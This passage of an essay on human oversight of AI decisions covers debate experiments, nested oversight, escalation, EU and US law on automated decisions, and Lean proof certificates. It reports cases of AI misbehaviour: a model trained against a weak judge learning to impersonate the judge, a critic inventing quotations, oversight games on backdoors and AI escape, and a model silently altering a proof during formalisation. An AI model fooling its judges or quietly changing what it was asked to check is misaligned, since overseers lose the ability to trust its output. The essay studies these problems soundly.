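That assumption often fails in hiring. Suppose the advertisement had asked for "the strongest candidates", and the debate came down to whether a two-year career break should count against applicant 412. The CV can't answer that, so the recruiter has to decide between two skilled advocates and may just pick the more persuasive one. The debate is still of some use because it shows the employer a question that a written rule could settle. But the rule would be the employer's choice, and no debate could show that it was correct.

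The decisive fact may also be missing from the application. If the CV says only "finance officer, 2019–2021", neither AI can prove what the job involved. The recruiter could phone the applicant, but that may take longer than reading the whole application. Or the recruiter could rule against whichever side lacks evidence, which penalises people who write short CVs. Even when a CV describes the job clearly, the description may be untrue.

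### Do people judge better after a debate?

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes short debates in 2022 that failed to help people answer questions about stories. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when only the debaters could read the source text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent advantage over a judge answering alone when everyone had the same information. A recruiter with 1,000 unread applications is closer to the judges in Khan's study, since the AIs have read the applications and the recruiter hasn't.

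Two later studies tested people who held strong or mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These people judged factual claims in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and in 448 sessions with a single copy that argued for a randomly chosen answer. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people in total, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

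| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued for a false answer, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time. *Confirmation bias* warns that people may defer too readily to a system they think knows more than they do. Two AIs that contradict each other leave the judge no single authority to defer to, which may be why debate did better. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing one adviser. Among sceptics, the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

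The newer result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. Debate made people more accurate in this study, but at 57.6% they still weren't reliable. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged those debates, and a group that size could quite easily get that score by guessing. They also started well below 50%, so anything that made them doubt their first answer would probably have raised their score. The people with one adviser started at 51% and had less room to improve.

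When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But this requires several people for each question, and the hypothetical employer is already short of reviewers.

It is unclear whether an AI could replace the human judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues instructed AI judges to imitate particular kinds of people, and after a debate these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

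### Debaters that learn to win

Nobody had trained the AIs in those two studies to win debates. Such training could make them better at finding errors, or just better at persuading the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

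The researchers then trained a critic alongside it, rewarding the critic more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and no longer collapsed afterwards. A model trained with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, developers can't see when a model has passed its peak and training should stop.

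The critic also learned to cheat. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, but Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made almost no difference to judges in debates without training.

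Kenton and colleagues think that unless debaters are restricted, they will by default learn in training to fool the judge. They also expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to recognise when a task has no objective answer. A recruiter can check a quotation against a CV in seconds, so an employer could require every debate to end on a point the recruiter can check in the file, but this would exclude many of the disputes that matter in hiring.

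### A chain of supervisors

If people can't judge a debate between very capable AIs, they might still supervise a weaker AI that supervises a stronger one, and so on up a chain. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would work. The researchers had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that is typically more capable. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11.

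For an opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability, they estimated the following chances that oversight would succeed:

| Game | Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret villain among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

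Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%.

The estimates fall further as the gap widens. A chain splits a large gap into smaller ones, which makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. To see how these effects combine, suppose the game favours the guard so strongly that it beats an equally capable opponent 10 times in 11. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, the researchers' formula gives:

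| Gap in general ability | Success with one step | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% (2 steps) |
| 800 points | 9% | 33% (4 steps) |
| 1,200 points | 1% | 19% (6 steps) |

The chain helps a great deal at the larger gaps, and still fails most of the time.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line beyond the models they tested, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that a system that passes one step can be trusted as the guard in the next. They also told the models to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. Since AI models played the guards, the study doesn't show how well people would do at the bottom of the chain.

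In nested oversight, people supervise only the weakest system, so their work need not grow with the output of the strongest. This appeals to an organisation with too much to check, but it leaves people with no direct evidence about the system that makes the decisions.

### Shorter checks and more of them

Most of this research concerns questions that are too hard for people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does, and reports no known research on extending human oversight to output on that scale.

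A method that makes a hard question easier may take more time. The tasks in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, one debate for each of the employer's 50,000 applications would take about 9,200 hours a month, more than twice as long as reading them all.

Checks of 30 seconds each would take 417 of the recruiters' 600 hours. But if applications grew by 30% a year, the checks would fill all 600 hours in about 17 months. After that, the time per check would have to fall by 23% every year just to stay within that limit. The logarithm in the theory of debate doesn't help, because it applies to the size of a single dispute. Doubling the length of one computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads, but the total reading still doubles when there are twice as many computations.

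The payroll example avoids the problem because it involves only one claim, about 1,000 applications. If the 50,000 applications were for 50 such vacancies, 50 debates of 11 minutes would take about nine hours. But each debate the challenger wins reveals only one mistake. If a shortlist leaves out five people who belong on it, the recruiter may need five debates to find them all, unless the first reveals a fault that the supplier can correct for everyone.

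### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An organisation can also save time through escalation, where AI decides most items and passes only the uncertain or disputed ones to a person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this as a game between a person and an AI agent, and proves that keeping oversight to a minimum can be safe under certain conditions.

In the earlier sampling example, the employer had 5,000 rejected applications just below the cut-off, 500 of them good. If the system escalated these, recruiters could read all 5,000 in about 417 hours and rescue many of the good applicants. The other 200 good applicants scored far below the cut-off, so the system would rate them unsuitable with high confidence and never refer them to a recruiter.

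Sending recruiters the cases on which two AIs disagree has the same weakness when the AIs' errors are correlated, because recruiters won't see the mistakes both AIs make. The employer would also have to send recruiters a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts on which the AIs agree.

Confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy, even when people rate their own. Carro and colleagues found that people's verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. If a senior reviewer rechecked all the others, they would have to recheck 724 of every 1,000 verdicts, and 69 confident mistakes would still get through. Rahman and colleagues also found that people were overconfident, especially when they felt most certain.

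Training can also make an AI's confidence less informative. In the mathematics experiment, the model without a critic learned to use authoritative language, which was associated with high rewards for wrong answers. A system trained this way might rarely report doubt, and people could mistake the resulting lack of escalated cases for good performance.

### Use by AI developers

*Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production. Companies may use them without disclosing it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank such methods for AI agents in real use. That seems fair for agents, since the experiments with people and with mathematics used short questions with known answers.

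Simpler versions are already in use. At the software company where output doubled, an AI reviewer examined most code changes, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its checker has blocked several actions. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption. He placed Anthropic at a stage where, *Comprehension Audits* reports, people manage automated development "by exception only". This is escalation applied to AI development, and it also misses mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

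The same paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. In the critique method OpenAI tested in 2024, by contrast, a programmer read the critic's comments and decided which to keep. A second copy is also likely to miss the same problems as the first.

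## What does the law ask of the person who signs off?

When AI systems both produce and check a verdict, a law may still require a person to sign off. Under most such laws, the test is whether someone took a real part in the decision, and a few specify what the person must read first.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

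*Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, makes it hard for the invented employer to argue that it never decided anything about the 49,600 applicants whose files nobody opened because the system only ranked them. In that case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency explained its method in outline but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

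The court held that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender generally couldn't, so applicants would lose a protection.

As Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The judgment gives no percentage at which a recommendation becomes a decision, so an organisation whose reviewers often depart from the score could argue that its case is different.

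The finding also covered only refusals, which matters for a hiring filter. Suppose the recruiters turn down 100 of the 400 applicants the system puts forward. The employer could truthfully report that people overrule a quarter of the system's recommendations, but everyone the system ranked too low would still be rejected. Reading a random sample of 300 rejected applications wouldn't change much, because 99.4% of the rejected applicants would still have been rejected without human involvement.

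Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In guidance finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically to produce a shortlist. High volume can therefore be a legal reason for making the first decision without human involvement.

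An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Handling these requests takes far less work than reviewing every applicant, but in the earlier example appeals reversed only 5% of the system's rejections of good applicants.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

Many organisations avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the machine's output. Courts in Amsterdam have considered how much that person must contribute, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged the suspected fraud, and members of a risk team in Kraków made the final decision.

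According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq's account of the lower court's ruling, Uber said that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, it found that the reviewers' role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had settled on the basis of a conversation with them after a first warning.

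The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court therefore found actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what the two reviewers contributed. It did not find that two were too few or that they had worked too fast. An interview is good evidence that a reviewer was involved because it can bring out facts the software lacked, though the reviewer could still ignore the answers. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its human review. It also said the rulings concerned a few drivers in specific circumstances between 2018 and 2020.

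The distinction also affects what people can find out about a decision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court required companies to disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weights, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. But the court limited this right to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides, and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request for a decision that was not fully automated.

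The narrower reading gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer, because doing so can take away the applicant's right to an explanation even if the reviewer changes no decisions. Only the test of symbolic involvement then prevents an employer from removing the applicant's rights by hiring someone to approve every decision.

People who win the right to an explanation may still not get an adequate one. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had explained its decision adequately to one driver but not to two others. The resulting penalty was nearly €600,000, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

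### Thousands of small decisions

Matching is harder to fit into Article 22 because a single match may have little effect, just as one passenger's fare has little effect on a driver. The Amsterdam court dealt with this by looking at Uber's pricing system as a whole, which affects drivers considerably because it sets the price of every ride. The drivers' lawyer said the rulings also treated the assignment of rides as automated decision-making.

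WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ in a Dutch collective action, argues more broadly that Uber breaks Article 22 by allocating rides and setting drivers' pay without human intervention, and that no exception applies. Consultants working for the foundation estimate that hourly earnings fell for 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset. This is the claimant's account, and its damages claim depends partly on that estimate.

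If the court agrees, Uber can hardly comply by having people approve each match while a passenger waits. It would need a different legal basis or a different way of allocating rides. People could set the rules and investigate complaints, but the Kraków reviewers' case doesn't settle whether the individual matches would still count as fully automated.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The original complaint had gone to the French authority, CNIL, whose *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention in some deactivations. These included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings.

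Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The fine shows that leaving people out can be expensive, but not how much they must do when they are included. It also came long after the drivers' complaint reached the CNIL in 2020, so a regulator may still be investigating a system years after the company has replaced it.

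### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act starts with the design of the system. Article 14 requires suppliers to build high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says that suppliers must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
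- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the duty is modest. A warning on the screen might satisfy it, though the physicians in the heart-sound study would not have learned from a warning that the AI's accuracy had fallen.

The supplier also has no control over how many files an employer gives its recruiters. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. The best argument against an impossible workload probably rests on the word "effectively" and the duty to provide support.

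Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrong matches, and each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of them. If their errors are unrelated, about four will get past both. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, all 20 will get through, the same as with one reviewer, which is why the checks need to be separate.

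However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. These are some of the places where a wrong match can do the most harm. Uber also required two employees to agree, and the appeal court still wanted to know what they had contributed.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and most other stand-alone high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. In November 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) still gave December 2027 as the date for most global companies. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to carry out the oversight or enforce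 it.

### Britain and the United States

After the Amsterdam rulings, James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, which had brought the cases, warned that the UK government planned to take these protections away from workers. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules, and companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, hear their objections, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

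Under the same Act's more explicit test, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Scoring job applicants is a form of profiling, so a recruiter who merely confirms the score would probably not count as meaningfully involved. The British test is thus much the same as the Amsterdam court's, but the result matters less because full automation is usually lawful in Britain.

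A California law on health insurance, in force since 2025, is more specific. AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening patients' files, which the company disputed. Such a practice would be hard to reconcile with a rule like this.

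On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed another law, about firing workers by AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22. Uber, too, said people had approved its decisions, and two Dutch courts disagreed about whether their approval was enough.

Other states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, are adding review duties for their own agencies (Spatola, 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*). Spatola worries that legislators treat the presence of a person as proof of judgement, when a system that saves time may also make officials less likely to question it.

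In the United States, responsibility may also extend to the software supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker sued Workday, which makes a widely used recruiting platform, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

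Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. But their reasoning resembles the SCHUFA judgment's, since the company producing the scores could not avoid responsibility merely by saying that its customers made the decisions. The supplier's responsibility may matter more to a rejected applicant than a recruiter's approval, because the supplier knows how the score works and the recruiter often doesn't.

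### Does a required reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm, because it reassures the public and so lets agencies adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without first showing that they are fit for purpose.

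Britain's school exams in 2020 show how this can happen. EDPS describes how the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A minister could have pointed to Ofqual's external advisory group as a safeguard, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case and decide whether to approve it. This standard is so demanding that many decisions agencies now make without algorithms would probably fail a similar one. It also does little for someone whom an approved system treats wrongly. But it would have exposed the problem at the invented employer before the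 first rejection, because the employer could not have produced evidence that recruiters oversee applications they never open.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system causes harm, the blame can fall on the nearest person, such as a reviewer, who had little control over it, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. She compares that person to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside.

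A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is partly such a case. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had a brake and a reason to watch the road, so some of the blame was fair, but the company had also given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge said people do badly.

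A recruiter who signs thousands of verdicts a day is in a weaker position, because paying closer attention would not give them time to read the files. If a rejected nurse sued, the employer could still produce the recruiter's name and a declaration that someone had reviewed her application. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the recruiter would not be to blame.

### Why a name can still matter

A named person can be worth having even if they rarely improve a decision. Suppose two employers use the same filter and wrongly reject the same 700 applicants. The first sends rejected applicants an automatic email. The second lets them write to a manager who has to answer, can see why the system rejected them and can reopen the case. If 35 of them appeal successfully, those 35 people get a fair hearing even though the filter is no more accurate.

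The manager also has to give reasons, and a reason that someone must defend is easier to challenge than a score. A manager who must answer for the results may refuse to use a filter they can't explain. If a regulator or court finds that the organisation acted unlawfully, it can establish who knew about the problem and did nothing. If no one is responsible, the supplier can blame the employer's settings and the employer can blame the software.

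Human oversight doesn't work if the person who signs off does so in name only. To explain a decision, they need access to the reasons for it, which the lender in the SCHUFA case generally wouldn't have had. They also need real authority to reverse the decision.

These benefits mostly require someone who hears appeals and someone senior who answers for the decision to use the filter and for how it performs, rather than a signature on every verdict. Giving those jobs to people with real power also reduces the risk that Elish describes. The GDPR already leans toward this approach, since the Dutch authority fined two Uber companies and not their employees. The case for signing each verdict is stronger where the law requires a professional to judge an individual's case, as California does for medical necessity, because the patient is entitled to that judgement before a denial.

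### Fourteen seconds per file

If applications tripled, the hypothetical employer's recruiters would have about 14 seconds for each file. None of the European rules sets a minimum review time, and the requirements of the new California law on firing will depend on how courts interpret "alone". The last column below is an interpretation of the other rules, and courts may disagree with it.

| Rule | What it asks for | Could 14 seconds be enough? |
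|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Involvement that is more than symbolic, which the company can demonstrate | Only for a narrow question |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement, considering the use of profiling | Only for a narrow question |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Possibly, on paper |
| AI Act, two-person check | Separate confirmation by two competent people | Possibly, on paper |
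| California law on medical necessity | A clinician's decision based on the patient's history and circumstances | Hardly ever |

A recruiter can see in 14 seconds whether a nurse uploaded a licence. If a missing licence is the only ground for rejection and the recruiter can reverse the rejection, the recruiter's involvement may well be meaningful. But nobody can assess a ten-year career in 14 seconds, so a court would need to know what the recruiter was checking as well as how long it took.

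The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so regulators can ask for evidence. A simple first check is to divide the hours that reviewers worked by the number of verdicts they signed, which gives the most time they could have spent on each verdict on average. Regulators can then check logs to see which files the reviewers opened. For Uber's team, the court would have wanted the reviewers' qualifications and some cases in which their work had made a difference.

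If a regulator relied on any one of these figures, it would soon become misleading. Reviewers required to spend two minutes on each file could leave files open while doing something else, and reviewers required to overrule 5% of verdicts could pick some at random. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement such as effective human oversight.

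A test with planted errors is harder to pass with paperwork alone. If reviewers catch 5 of 50 planted errors, the regulator can be fairly confident that they catch fewer than about one in four errors of that kind, regardless of their job description. Spatola adds that the test should come after people have used the system for some time. In his research, people who had come to rely on an AI that gave direct answers got worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later went wrong.

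The planted errors should include unfair recommendations that suit the employer. The EDPS describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, which more time per file would not have solved.

This evidence covers only verdicts that a person had the chance to review, so a regulator would also have to demand a random sample of the applications that nobody opened.

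## Can the last check be handed over completely?

A recruiter with 14 seconds per file adds so little that the invented employer might ask whether it needs one. Leaving the law aside, the answer depends on how anyone could tell whether a verdict is right. Some outputs come with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple procedure can use to confirm the output is correct. A machine can do the last check on those at least as well as a person. For other outputs, such as the result of a cancer screening, later events show who was right. Usually, neither a certificate nor later events can show whether one applicant deserves an interview more than another.

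### A match that a short program can confirm

Suppose the employer has three applicants for three vacancies. Each applicant ranks the vacancies, and each manager ranks the applicants:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Payroll | Accounts | Sales |
| Bilal | Payroll | Sales | Accounts |
| Carla | Accounts | Payroll | Sales |
| Payroll manager | Carla | Bilal | Ada |
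| Accounts manager | Ada | Carla | Bilal |
| Sales manager | Ada | Bilal | Carla |

The matching software puts Ada in accounts, Bilal in sales and Carla in payroll. A matching is stable if no applicant and manager would both rather have each other than the partner they got. The mathematicians Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists in a case like this. To confirm that this one is stable, we only need to look at the jobs that each applicant would have preferred:

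- Ada would rather work in payroll, but the payroll manager prefers Carla.
- Bilal would also rather work in payroll, but the manager prefers Carla to him too.
- Carla would rather work in accounts, but the accounts manager prefers Ada.

Now suppose the software had put Ada in payroll, Bilal in sales and Carla in accounts. This matching is unstable because Bilal prefers payroll to sales and the payroll manager prefers Bilal to Ada. One such pair is enough to make it unstable, even though it looks better for the applicants, two of whom get their first choice.

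People can check the software's answer without knowing how the software found it. If it matches 1,000 applicants to 1,000 vacancies, the check has to consider the 999,000 other possible pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. A person could inspect the short checking program once and then leave every later check to it.

But the program checks a matching only against the rankings it is given. Suppose the payroll manager never read the files and copied her ranking from the employer's filter, which had marked Ada down for a career break. If she had read them, she would have ranked Ada first, Bilal second and Carla third. Ada and the manager would then prefer each other to their assigned matches, so the matching that passed the check is unstable and the one that failed is stable. The program worked correctly both times but approved the wrong matching because the manager's ranking didn't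 reflect what she wanted.

Applicants' rankings can mislead too, for example if nobody told Carla about a fourth vacancy she would have liked best. Some sets of rankings also allow several stable matchings, and one may suit the applicants better while another suits the managers. The program can confirm that each is stable, but a person has to decide whose preferences should count more.

### What a proof checker confirms

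Mathematics has the most reliable certificates. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The same small program checks every proof, so the author doesn't have to be trustworthy. The reader still has to check that the code adds no assumptions of its own and never uses "sorry", the keyword that lets an author skip a step.

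Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts a long time, but AI has quickly made it much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. By November the company had cut the time to 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which no one had fully understood and whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. It reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

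noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with a Lean proof for each. The release was 249 pages long, and nobody will read the 13 million lines of code. But to check whether the theorems are true, someone who trusts Lean needs to read only the formal statements of the results and the definitions they use. In Naito's inequality, L is the time a proper review takes, and a certificate greatly reduces it.

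A person still has to read the statement, and it is easy to get this wrong. Suppose someone proves that a program always returns a list in alphabetical order. The program could meet that requirement by always returning an empty list. Similarly, an empty shortlist would satisfy a machine-checked guarantee that everyone on the employer's nursing shortlist holds a licence. The statement should also have required that every licensed applicant be on the shortlist, but a proof checker cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

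### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release included certificates for only some of its results. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. Quanta Magazine instead reports formal proofs for about a third, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative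 who said that about half had been released without full verification.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs or correct claims, hypotheses or citations. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to its own audit, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

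People had read so few of the 722 manuscripts that the three withdrawals (0.4%) don't show how many contain errors. The list of summaries alone runs to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

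Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and it labelled at least one of the major results a hallucination. Without a certificate, a reader can't tell which AI system is right. A Lean proof of the right statement would settle the question, regardless of the public model's answer.

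The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for a certified result either, because a correct Lean proof is no less correct if the model failed at thousands of other problems. For the uncertified results, it would help to know how often the model produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which might help answer this.

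Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have protected readers' time without a quota on submissions or an AI judge of quality. It would also have delayed good results that are hard to formalise, though at the recent pace of formalisation such delays may soon be short.

A certificate doesn't show whether a result is interesting. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* likewise says that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's significance. Even if Lean certified all 372 families, Buzzard would still have to decide which ones deserve a week of his time. If he left that to an AI ranking, he would again be relying on a judgement without a certificate.

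### When the certificate belongs to something else

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. If a statement doesn't match, the AI has proved the wrong theorem. This is the specification gap, the difference between what someone wanted and what they wrote down for the machine to check.

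A similar gap can open between two versions of a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The theorem is true, but the researchers wrote a false proof of it. They factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are never negative in this range. At x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but this product equals −1, so the factorisation is wrong. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model quietly used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result.

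The theorem now has a valid certificate, but the written proof is still wrong. A teacher who used this method to mark homework would have given a student full marks for that proof.

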